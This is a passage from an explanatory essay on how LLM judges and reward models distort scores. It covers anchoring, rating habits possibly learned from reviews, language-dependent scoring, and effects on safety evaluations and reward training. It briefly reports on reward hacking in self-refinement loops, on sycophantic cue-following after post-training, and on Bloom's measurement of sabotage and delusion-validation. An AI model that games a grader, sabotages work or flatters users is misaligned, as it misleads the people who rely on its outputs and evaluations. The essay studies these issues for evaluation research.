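Earlier items can also push scores in the opposite direction. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), models labelled batches of search passages from 0 to 3. In each batch, the first few passages were either all perfectly relevant or all irrelevant, and the rest deserved a 2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B scored the later passages lower after perfectly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones. Human assessors show the same contrast effect. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, showed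 it only in the shortest batches, and in the longest its scores moved slightly the other way.

It is not clear why earlier items pull later scores toward them in one study and push them away in the other. The grader may compare passages directly when they are about the same query, but continue the pattern after a run of "no" answers. Either way, the score depends on which items came first. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item.

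### Progress that did not happen

Anchoring can make a series of revisions look successful when the text has not improved. Suppose an essay deserves a 6 but gets a 4 at first through bad luck, and none of the later revisions makes it any better. One grader scores each version afresh. A second sees the previous score and gives it half the weight, and a third does the same but also adds half a point because the text is a revision. For the last two:

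new score = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × previous score + credit for revising

| Round | Scores afresh | Sees previous score | Also credits revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 5.50 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 5.75 | 6.63 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 5.88 | 6.81 |

The second grader's score rises every round only because the grader is slowly recovering from its first mistake. The third ends up near 7, a point too high, because each round keeps half of the credit from the round before. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists this kind of credit as refinement-aware bias, a tendency to judge an answer differently because it has been refined.

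*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effect. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the model, which could still see the earlier rounds, scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. Its scores rose well above those of human annotators, whose scores fell in the last round. When the same model saw each essay on its own, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores was smaller for GPT-4.

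One essay, about leading a school choral-speaking team, shows how loosely the scores followed the text. The judge scored five qualities separately, and the scores averaged 5.8 for the original and 7.6 for the first revision. The next revision reworded the opening paragraph and added two sentences about leadership at the end, and the average rose to 8.6. The author model then returned the essay unchanged, but the average fell to 8.0 and the score for details dropped from 9 to 7.

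Anchoring probably doesn't explain the whole result. The gap between the judge and the annotators became statistically insignificant when the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds, even when the judge was given more. If the judge had been following its old scores, a longer history should not have helped. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context come to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge scores highly but the annotators don't.

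A loop can also hide progress. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a failing score in the prompt made most of the models less likely to pass a text, so a revision that deserved to pass could go back for another round. To check whether its revisions helped, a team can have the grader score the first and last drafts in separate prompts that don't identify which draft is which.

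## Whether the habits come from online reviews

The simplest explanation for why graders' scores resemble star ratings is that models copied reviewers. The blogger sackfield argues for this in *AIs favourite number*. When people ask a model for a random number from 1 to 10, it mostly answers with something close to 7, as humans do, and sackfield attributes this to the human writing it learned from. On this view, a model picks up other numerical habits the same way, including the habit of rating products around four stars out of five.

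As a small test, sackfield had a model score 100 random pieces of code from GitHub out of 10. The average was about 7, so a 7 from that model meant ordinary code rather than good code. The post does not name the model, and without reference scores the test can't show whether the code deserved its 7s. But the post states the argument clearly, and the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Reviews with numeric ratings are common in the text that models learn from.
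2. Models learn which numbers are frequent in which kind of text.
3. A request to score something leads a model to continue as a reviewer would.
4. Post-training leaves the habit in place.

### How many reviews models learn from

Training text certainly contains reviews, but it is hard to say how many. The 280 million reviews that Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl studied would come to 28 billion tokens if they averaged 100 tokens each, equal to about 0.35% of the 8 trillion tokens in SmolLM3's main pretraining stage. A real corpus could hold many more reviews, from smaller sites and blogs, or far fewer, because some large sites block the programs that collect web text.

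Reviews could have a large influence on scoring even if they are a small share of all text, because they presumably make up a much larger share of the text in which somebody rates something. However, many sites show star ratings as images, which a program that extracts the words from a page may drop. The model would then get the praise without the number.

### Common numbers and the numbers models write

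Licht and colleagues report that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in Dolma, an open collection of pretraining text, compared with about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent. A model that reproduced these frequencies would write 25 about five times as often as 24 or 26. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when it scored news summaries, giving 90 and 95 more often than 92. But the counts cover text of every kind, so they could explain a bias toward round numbers even if reviews had no effect.

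Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, looked at whether models reproduce the digit frequencies of their training text. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many real-world collections of numbers:

P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. Digits in OLMo-mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte training corpus, follow this pattern closely. Researchers wrote seven sets of number problems whose correct answers used every digit equally often, and all six open models they tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1s often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. When the model made a mistake, its first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

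Shao and colleagues traced the excess mostly to neurons in the models' last layers that raise the probability of a particular digit. They switched off the 0.01% of these neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing a digit. The table shows the results for problems that asked for the value of a formula.

| Model | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after | Change in accuracy (points) |
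|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.3% | 11.2% | +0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6% | 11.5% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 14.9% | +1.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.7% | 12.4% | −0.40 |

These neurons therefore produce some of the extra 1s, but the experiment doesn't show how they came to do so. Shao and colleagues say they have found a correlation with the training text, and that proving a cause would mean changing the text and retraining the model.

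Benford's law wrongly predicts that graders will give mostly low scores. A grader that followed it on a scale of 1 to 9 would give more 1s than any other score and average 3.4, whereas real graders more often err on the high side. If number frequencies explain their scores, the frequencies must come from a narrower kind of text, such as reviews. Models very likely learn how number frequencies differ between kinds of text, because predicting the next token well requires assigning high probability to a 5 after a delighted product review and to a 1 at the start of many other numbers. But the arithmetic experiment did not test whether they do.

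### Whether models rate things as reviewers do

Some researchers use language models to imitate users of film or shopping sites. Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *SimUSER*, created 1,000 simulated users, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, and compared their film ratings with those on MovieLens. The two distributions were very similar, with a peak at 4 and few 1s or 2s.

The simulated users may not have been copying online reviewers, because each one had a real person's past ratings in its memory and instructions on how picky to be. The researchers based these instructions on that person's average rating, from "extremely picky" below 3.5 stars to "not picky" at 4.5 or above. They added them because they expected the model to be too positive otherwise. Agent4Rec, an earlier system, gave fewer 1s and 2s than real users do, and its written opinions were too positive even when its ratings were low.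 A model that copied human reviewers should instead write opinions harsher than its ratings, like the employers who called work "terrible" and gave it two stars.

A follow-up system trained directly on human ratings was slightly more accurate than the earlier one. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to compare the rating a person gave with other ratings the model might have chosen. Its typical error on MovieLens was 0.469 stars, against 0.502 for the earlier system. The two systems used different underlying models, so the small gain is only weak evidence that models already know most of what there is to learn about film ratings.

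In a harder test, Ryu and Yanaka (2025, *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*) showed eight models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, five of a person's reviews, with their ratings, and asked how that person would rate something new. For films, o3's predictions had smaller errors than the average of the person's five past ratings. For books and recipes, the models did worse than this average.

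Most of the book and recipe ratings were at the top of the scale. A model that had learned the usual distribution of online ratings should have predicted them accurately, since a high guess would nearly always be close. The models' errors on these ratings are therefore evidence against simple copying. The comparison measures only the size of the errors, not their direction, so it doesn't show whether the models were too strict.

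Other results suggest that models don't reliably adopt the rating convention of the setting described in the prompt. GPT-4.1 underestimated the ratings that baseball fans gave, while three models were too generous to machine-learning papers, even though the human reviewers' stricter ratings are public. GPT-5-mini's ratings of chief executives look more like those given by regular Yelp users than like a J-shaped distribution, but they look just as much like the ratings that managers give their staff.

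### Scores before and after post-training

If graders learn their habits from reviews, the habits should already exist in base models, before any post-training. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The models scored machine translations, corrections of grammatical errors and the difficulty of words, all from 0 to 9. Each score was the average of ten attempts.

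The post-trained models' scores for translations and corrections often piled up near 8, even where the human scores had a quite different distribution. The base models' scores were more spread out. To measure the difference, the researchers used kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. Kurtosis is large when nearly all the scores are close together and a few are far from them. For example, a grader that gives 99% of translations an 8 and the rest a 0 has a kurtosis of about 95. The table shows some of the results, along with each model's correlation with human scores.

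| Translation | Model | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, post-trained | Correlation, base | Correlation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| English to German | Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | Llama 3 | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| English to German | Qwen2 | 0.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Romanian to English | Llama 3 | 0.56 | −1.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
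| Nepali to English | Mistral | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

In the most extreme case, Gemma gave almost every German translation about the same score after post-training, and its scores became nearly useless. Kurtosis rose in all 12 grammar-correction comparisons but fell in 13 of the 28 translation comparisons, mostly for Llama 3 and Qwen2.

Kurtosis can fall even if scores remain clustered. A grader that gives half 3s and half 7s has a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. Llama 3's −1.45 on Romanian could come from two peaks instead of one. The plots of the scores are therefore better evidence than the kurtosis figures, and they show no strong clustering for Nepali and Sinhala after post-training. Sato and colleagues suggest that post-training data contains less of these languages.

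The finding counts against the idea that graders copy reviewers but does not refute it. Base models follow instructions poorly, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that some of the spread in the models' scores may be random. The base version of Mistral gave scores that correlated at between −0.01 and 0.04 with human scores on four of the ten translation and grammar datasets. It was hardly doing the task on those four, so its scores there are weak evidence of how it would grade.

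Averaging ten attempts could also hide the score a base model writes most often. If a base model ignored the translation, wrote 8 half of the time and otherwise picked one of the other nine digits at random, the averages of ten such scores would form a rough bell curve around 6, with no peak at 8. A post-trained model that wrote 8 nearly every time would still show a peak there. Reading the probability of each digit directly, as Thelwall and Yang did with ChatGPT, would avoid this problem.

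Post-training might also strengthen a tendency the base model already has. Suppose a base model is 1.5 times as likely to write an 8 as a 7. If post-training had the effect of raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1, the 8 would become about five times as likely as the 7. Post-training would then have caused the pile-up at 8, but the initial tendency toward 8 would have come from pretraining.

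Even so, that 8 could not have come directly from reviews, since reviewers rarely use a scale of 0 to 9. GPT-5-mini also scored high on scales such as −5 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48, which probably no review site has ever used. If a model learned the habit from reviews, it must have learned something more general, such as that acceptable things belong near the top of any scale.

### School marks, agreeableness and loss of variety

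The models could have learned the same habit from school marks because, as Stureborg and colleagues noted, academic marking also often neglects the lower part of the scale. A model could pick this up from exam results, marking guides and student forums without reading any product reviews. School marks fit some results better than reviews do, because they lack the many one-star ratings that a grader would be expected to learn from shopping sites. Most of the argument about copying would still apply if the models copied school marks instead of reviews.

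Alternatively, post-training may make models agreeable, since the people whose preferences guide it may well favour encouragement over harsh criticism. An agreeable grader would give generous scores whatever its pretraining data contained.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for a related weakness by giving base and post-trained models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue could be a user's remark that the answer is probably C, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a false record of the model's previous answer. The table shows how many times each model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the cue's wrong answer when the cue was added.

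| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model gave way to the cues 0.2% to 3.9% as often as the post-trained one. These percentages compare counts rather than rates, so part of the gap could come from base models getting fewer questions right to begin with. But the researchers also examined the base models' internals and found only faint traces of the cues' influence, which supports their view that most of the weakness comes from post-training.

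Qwen2.5 is an exception. Its developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues think this may explain the base model's behaviour, though they could not test it. If they are right, a recent base model may have learned a chatbot's habits during pretraining as well as those of human writers. Comparisons like the one by Sato and colleagues would then be harder to interpret with newer models.

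Gupta and colleagues tested letters, not ratings, and giving in to a suggested answer is different from giving high scores. Their result makes it plausible that post-training creates a tendency to please, but it doesn't show that this tendency raises grades. Some results point the other way. Three of the four models that scored clock drawings graded them severely. When Licht and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate how negative campaign advertisements were on a scale of 1 to 9, it gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. An 8 on that scale isn't praise, so agreeableness can't explain why the model chose it so often.

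Sato and colleagues set out to test whether loss of variety explains the clustering. They expected post-trained models to give less varied scores because earlier research had found that their answers were less varied. Loss of variety accounts well for the clustering, but it doesn't explain why the scores cluster near 8 instead of 3. That requires another explanation, which could be reviews, school marks or agreeableness. The causes may add up. Pretraining could make high numbers more likely, and post-training could then turn a mild preference into a fixed habit.

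### The same answers in 23 languages

Rating conventions differ between countries, so a grader that had copied them might score differently in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders' scores vary by language. They had eight AI graders score chatbot prompts and answers in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Four were LLM judges, which scored from 1 to 5 with instructions in the same language as the answer. The other four were reward models, whose scores the researchers converted to standard deviations to make them comparable.

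| Language | LLM judges' average | Rank out of 23 | Reward models' average | Rank out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 1 | 0.22 | joint 3 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 2 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | joint 4 | −0.14 | 17 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 7 | 0.29 | 2 |
| English | 3.25 | joint 17 | −0.54 | 23 |
| French | 3.23 | 22 | −0.30 | 20 |
| Italian | 3.20 | 23 | −0.07 | 15 |

The judges' average scores for the same content differed by half a point across languages, which is a large gap on a scale that spans four points. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on two sets of prompts. Hindi and Hebrew were always among the three languages with the highest scores, and English was always among the three with the lowest. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its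 share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was −0.81.

Checking only how the graders ranked answers would have missed most of this. Pairwise accuracy was often above 90%, and each grader's average over all languages was between 80% and 91%. But when the researchers accepted every answer above the median score, the share of accepted answers differed by 43 percentage points between languages on a set of difficult chat prompts. On a set of safety prompts, one reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", it scored the worse of two answers below the cut-off in English (−4.51) and above it in Ukrainian (+3.57), though it ranked the better answer first in both languages.

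Subtracting each language's average deviation from the scores reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 points to 11.6, averaged over the reward models and prompt sets. This correction only works if the software identifies the language correctly. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Under the English cut-off, 75% of the mixed prompts passed instead of the intended 50%.

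Zhou and colleagues open their paper by contrasting Tabelog with Google Maps, but only as an analogy, and they did not test whether graders follow local review conventions. Their results give little sign that graders do. If graders had copied these conventions, Japanese scores should be low and English scores high, since many of the most inflated ratings come from American platforms, but English was among the strictest languages.

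The Japanese scores don't fit a simple explanation either. Three of the four main judges scored Japanese answers higher than English ones on all four sets of prompts. M-Prometheus, the only judge trained specifically to evaluate text in many languages, scored Japanese lower on all four. Japanese was among the three languages GPT-4.1-mini scored most strictly, but so was English. The judges were scoring chatbot answers, not restaurants, so a convention for rating restaurants might not have carried over. The reward models are a more serious problem for the copying explanation, because their scores also shifted with the language even though they are given no scale and don't output written digits.

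### Why unfamiliar languages score higher

The researchers suspected that graders are more generous when they are unsure. They measured uncertainty by how surprising an answer was to the language model from which each reward model had been built:

surprise = −Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 50% and 10% has a total surprise of 0.7 + 2.3 = 3.0. The researchers used the total instead of the average per token because models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens, which hides the difference when surprise is averaged. For one model, the average total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the per-token averages were almost identical.

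Languages with more surprising text received higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 when the researchers pooled the reward models and between 0.35 and 0.67 for individual models. Other measures gave similar results. For instance, two of the LLM judges gave higher scores in languages where their own repeated judgments disagreed more.

Uncertainty isn't the whole explanation, however. Zhou and colleagues treated each score as a sum:

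score = quality of the content + β × surprise + language offset + error

The language still helped to predict the score in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and prompt set after accounting for how surprising the answers were. Within a single language, more surprising answers did not consistently score higher. On the difficult chat prompts, one reward model gave more surprising answers higher scores in all 23 languages, while another gave them lower scores in all 23.

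Part of the effect may be compression of scores into a narrower range rather than general leniency. The researchers analysed the scores of the worse answer in each pair. A grader that reads Hindi less well than English will miss more of the flaws in a bad answer and so score it too high, even if it is not more lenient in Hindi overall. The reward models' scores fit this explanation, with the widest spread in English and some of the narrowest in Hindi, Persian and Turkish. Scoring the better answers in the same way would help to separate the two explanations. General leniency in Hindi should raise the scores of good answers about as much as those of bad ones, whereas compression should raise them less or even lower them.

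### A test with altered reviews

Researchers could directly test whether reviews shape an AI grader's scores by changing the reviews in its training data. They could train three copies of a small model from scratch. One would learn from ordinary web text, another from the same text without reviews, and the third from the same text with lower ratings in the reviews, so that a delighted customer gives three stars instead of five. All three would go through identical post-training and score a set of texts that already have trusted reference scores.

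If graders learn their scoring habits from reviews, the model trained on the lowered ratings should give lower scores than the one trained on the originals, and the difference should already be visible in the base models' probabilities. If all three models give similar scores, the high scores come from somewhere else. Lowering the ratings would be more informative than removing the reviews, because a model trained without reviews would also miss much of the praise and complaint it learns to judge quality from. The same method would work for school marks. Shao and colleagues leave this kind of experiment on digits in general to future work.

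Researchers could also continue training an existing model on altered reviews, which would be much cheaper. But this would show only that reviews can change a grader's scores, not that they produced the scores we see today.

Another experiment would take even less compute because it needs no training. A researcher could give a base model the same restaurant description several times, each time followed by "stars on Tabelog", "stars on Google Maps", "marks out of 5" or a neutral phrase, and record the probability it assigns to each score. If the probabilities barely changed, it would be hard to argue that the model had learned a separate convention for each site.

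## What distorted scores do to evaluations and reward models

The harm from a distorted score depends on how people use the score, whatever caused the distortion. A constant shift matters only to people who rely on the level of the scores, such as those who apply a cut-off. Compression and clustering can also hurt people who only need a ranking, because real differences can become ties.

A shift that varies with language, topic or style can also reverse rankings. If a grader adds 1.5 points to answers in Hindi and nothing to answers in English, a Hindi answer worth 5 gets 6.5 and outranks an English answer worth 6. A shift preserves rankings when it is the same for all the items compared. A grader that scores poetry a point too high can still pick the best of four poems, but it will rate a poem above an equally good essay.

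### Counting cases above a cut-off

Safety evaluations often report how many conversations reach a certain score for bad behaviour. In this invented example, a judge scores 100 conversations with each of two models on a scale from 1 (no bad behaviour) to 10 (severe), and the evaluation counts the conversations that score 7 or more.

| Correct score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 80 | 70 |
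| 6 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8–10 | 10 | 5 |
| **Counted with correct scores** | **15** | **10** |
| **Counted if the judge adds a point** | **20** | **30** |
| **Counted if the judge subtracts a point** | **10** | **5** |

A judge that scores every conversation one point too high triples Model B's rate and reverses the ranking of the models, making B look worse than A, even though it never scores a milder conversation above a more severe one. The size of the error depends on how many cases lie just below the cut-off. Running more conversations would reduce the random error in both rates but not this one.

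The effect of compression depends on the cut-off. The compressing grader described earlier, whose score is 3.5 + 0.5 × quality, accepts the right items at a cut-off of 7, because it scores items worth 7 correctly. At a cut-off of 8 it accepts only items worth 9 or more, and at a cut-off of 6 it accepts everything worth at least 5.

Clustered scores make the number of cases counted sensitive to the exact cut-off. If a judge gives many 7s and hardly any 6s, moving the cut-off from 7 to 6 changes little, but moving it from 7 to 8 could remove most of the cases. Reporting the count at neighbouring cut-offs would reveal this.

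### How Bloom counts misaligned behaviour

Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A model reads a description of the behaviour and invents scenarios that might provoke it. It then plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test. A judge then reads the transcript and scores the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

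*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports rates for 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and going along with a user's delusions. Claude Opus 4.1 ran the evaluations, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. Anthropic's related tool Petri searches more broadly for unexpected behaviour, which a team can then measure with Bloom. *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' version for the Inspect evaluation framework, also scores from 1 to 10.

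To validate the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Rank correlation doesn't measure whether a judge scores too high or too low overall, but the researchers also grouped the scores into 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently in the lowest and highest groups. The highest group begins at the cut-off used for the elicitation rate, so this check is directly relevant to that rate. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where Opus 4.1 scored low and the humans high, or the reverse.

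This is good evidence that the judge isn't far off in general, but weak evidence for any particular rate. Forty transcripts across 12 behaviours is only three or four for each, too few to detect a one-point shift on a single behaviour. The researchers also acknowledge that they refined the judge's prompts using mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models.

Bloom does detect large differences. The researchers used prompts to give models ten quirks and compared each altered model with the same model in its normal state. The elicitation rates clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often as the altered one.

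When the researchers ran each scenario five times, scores varied most from run to run in scenarios with middling averages. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, hardly ever changed their score when judging the same transcript again, whereas GPT-5's scores varied considerably, and more so for transcripts with high averages. Bloom can also report the average score, which is easier to interpret when it is unclear how high or low the judge tends to score. Shifting every score by one point moves the average by about one point, but it can change the elicitation rate by almost any amount.

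### Choosing the best of several answers

Some systems generate several answers to a prompt and deliver the one with the highest score. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which answer is chosen, but when answers tie for the highest score, the system has to choose among them at random. Suppose four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system will deliver an average quality of about 0.74, no matter how well the judge distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones.

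Landesberg tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on this task with 5,000 prompts and four answers to each. GPT-5's scores tied on 66.5% of the pairs he examined, while the reference labels tied on 16.1%. He measured how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best possible choice − random choice)

Each term is the average quality of the chosen answers. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible improvement and picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

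GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would find acceptable. But most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the labels), so the overall correlation mainly showed that both were low for answers to the same prompts. Among answers to a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

### Benchmarks that rank chatbots

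Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge compares each chatbot's answer with one from a baseline model. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges rate five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and then give an overall verdict. If a judge follows the criteria, they should largely predict the verdict:

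verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

The researchers also tried a version with squares and products of the criteria, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way. The table shows the share of the variation in verdicts that the criteria did not explain.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | – |
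| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

The five criteria also overlapped heavily. In one of the two groups of chatbots, the average rank correlation across the judges was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. This resembles the halo effect in essay grading, and it means users can't learn much from the benchmark about, for example, style as distinct from correctness.

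Feuer and colleagues conclude that the rankings from such benchmarks can be largely noise. The unexplained variation doesn't quite establish that, because a judge might be responding to something real that the criteria omit, such as whether an answer is in the format the user requested. Even then, the verdict wouldn't measure what the criteria describe.

Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counting strong preferences three times as much as weak ones, and calculates a rating for each chatbot. At this stage almost no variation remains unexplained (R² = 0.998). Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. Averaging must account for part of the change, since each rating combines hundreds of verdicts and random errors cancel out. But averaging does not remove a consistent preference, such as a judge favouring a certain style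 on all 500 requests.

When the judges rated each criterion separately instead of all at once, their scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. The study covers only one benchmark. Its judges are also old now, and newer ones may follow their criteria more closely.

### Two ways to train a reward model on scores

Developers who have numeric scores for a set of answers can train a reward model by regression. This method penalizes the squared gap between the model's output r and the score s that an answer y to prompt x received:

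regression loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

They can also turn the scores into preferences and use the Bradley–Terry loss, where y⁺ is the higher-scoring answer, y⁻ is the lower-scoring one and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z):

Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose a judge scores two answers one point too high, giving them 8 and 6 when they deserve 7 and 5. Regression trains the reward model to output 8 and 6, so it copies the extra point. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs. It is 0.127 for either pair, so it doesn't train the reward model to match the judge's level.

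An intermediate method applies regression to the difference between two scores:

difference loss = ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (s₁ − s₂))²

This keeps the size of the gap but ignores the overall level. The table shows how each method handles a distortion in the judge's scores.

| Distortion in the scores | Regression | Difference regression | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point too high everywhere | Copies it | Removes it | Removes it |
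| Too high for some prompts | Copies it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Gaps half as large as they should be | Copies it | Copies it | Ignores it, unless it causes ties |
| Too high for a certain style of answer | Copies it | Copies it | Copies it |

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse regression on scores and on differences mathematically. They assume that a score is the sum of a part that the reward model can learn and a shift that depends only on the prompt:

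score = f(x, y) + b(x) + noise

When the reward model can't represent the shift b(x), their error bound for ordinary regression contains a term that doesn't go away with more data. Regression on the difference between two answers' scores removes this term, because both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same shift. They also construct a case where regression on differences succeeds but regression on the scores themselves fails.

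However, differences don't always work better. If the answers to each prompt are very similar, subtracting one from another leaves little to learn from, and random error can outweigh the benefit. For linear reward models, Lee and colleagues find that either method can perform better. In earlier experiments that they review, training on pairs improved results in mathematics and in judging speech quality, but gave no consistent advantage in Atari games.

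### From scores to preference pairs

Turning scores into preferences is simple. If four answers to a prompt receive 9, 8, 8 and 6, they form six pairs, five with a winner and one tie. UltraFeedback, an influential early dataset by Cui and colleagues, used GPT-4's ratings in this way. As Lee and colleagues describe, its creators trained a reward model on the pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss that included a margin. In general form:

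loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

The margin m rewards the model for scoring the winner further above the loser. If m grows with the gap between the ratings, some of the compression in those ratings, which would not otherwise affect Bradley–Terry training, does affect it.

HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA released in 2024, used ratings from people instead of GPT-4. The raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the developers trained reward models to predict those scores by regression. Regression treats tied answers as equal targets, but it also trains the model to match how generously the raters scored.

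The simplest way to handle ties when training on pairs is to drop them, but this can discard much of the data. Landesberg's 5,000 prompts with four answers each would give 30,000 pairs, and dropping ties at a rate of 66.5% would leave about 10,000. The remaining pairs would also include fewer close decisions, which a reward model most needs training on.

Developers can instead count a tie as half a win for each answer. With d as the gap between the reward model's two outputs, the loss becomes:

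tie loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This is smallest at d = 0, so minimizing it pulls the two outputs together. That is right if the answers are equally good, but wrong if they deserved 8.4 and 7.6 and the judge rounded both to 8.

Some newer datasets combine regression with comparisons. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) built one from 6,000 mathematics and coding problems. For each problem, they took a good explanation of how to solve it and had a language model create several versions, each with a deliberate flaw such as a wrong operation or a missing case. An LLM judge then scored every version from 0 to 10 overall and on five separate criteria.

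The researchers cut the scores for the criteria into five labels, with 0 to just under 2 becoming label 0 and 8 to 10 becoming label 4. A judge that is one point too generous would therefore change the label of every explanation that deserved between 7 and 8, but not of one that deserved 6.5. The training loss has three parts:

total loss = label loss + 0.5 × overall-score loss + 0.7 × ranking loss

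The label loss trains the reward model to predict the five labels. The overall-score loss is a regression loss that is less sensitive to large errors. The ranking loss is a Bradley–Terry loss that compares the original explanation with versions the researchers damaged. Because they know which explanation is the original, they don't need the judge's scores to choose the winner, and they lose no pairs when those scores tie.

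On mathematics problems outside its training data, the resulting reward model ranked the original above a flawed version 99.15% of the time. The flaws came from the same process as those in the training data, so accuracy on mistakes that models make naturally could be lower.

### Eight answers in a group

In reinforcement learning, a model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be an LLM judge, a reward model or a program that checks the answer. Bradley–Terry reward models are still used for open-ended tasks that no program can check, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026).

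A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. In the version that *FairJudge* (2026) sets out, each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a judge scores eight answers as 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The mean is 8, and the squared distances from it average 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

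| Score | Number of answers | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | +1 | +2 |

Only two of the eight answers receive a signal. The other six may range in quality from 7.6 to 8.4, but the model doesn't learn which are better.

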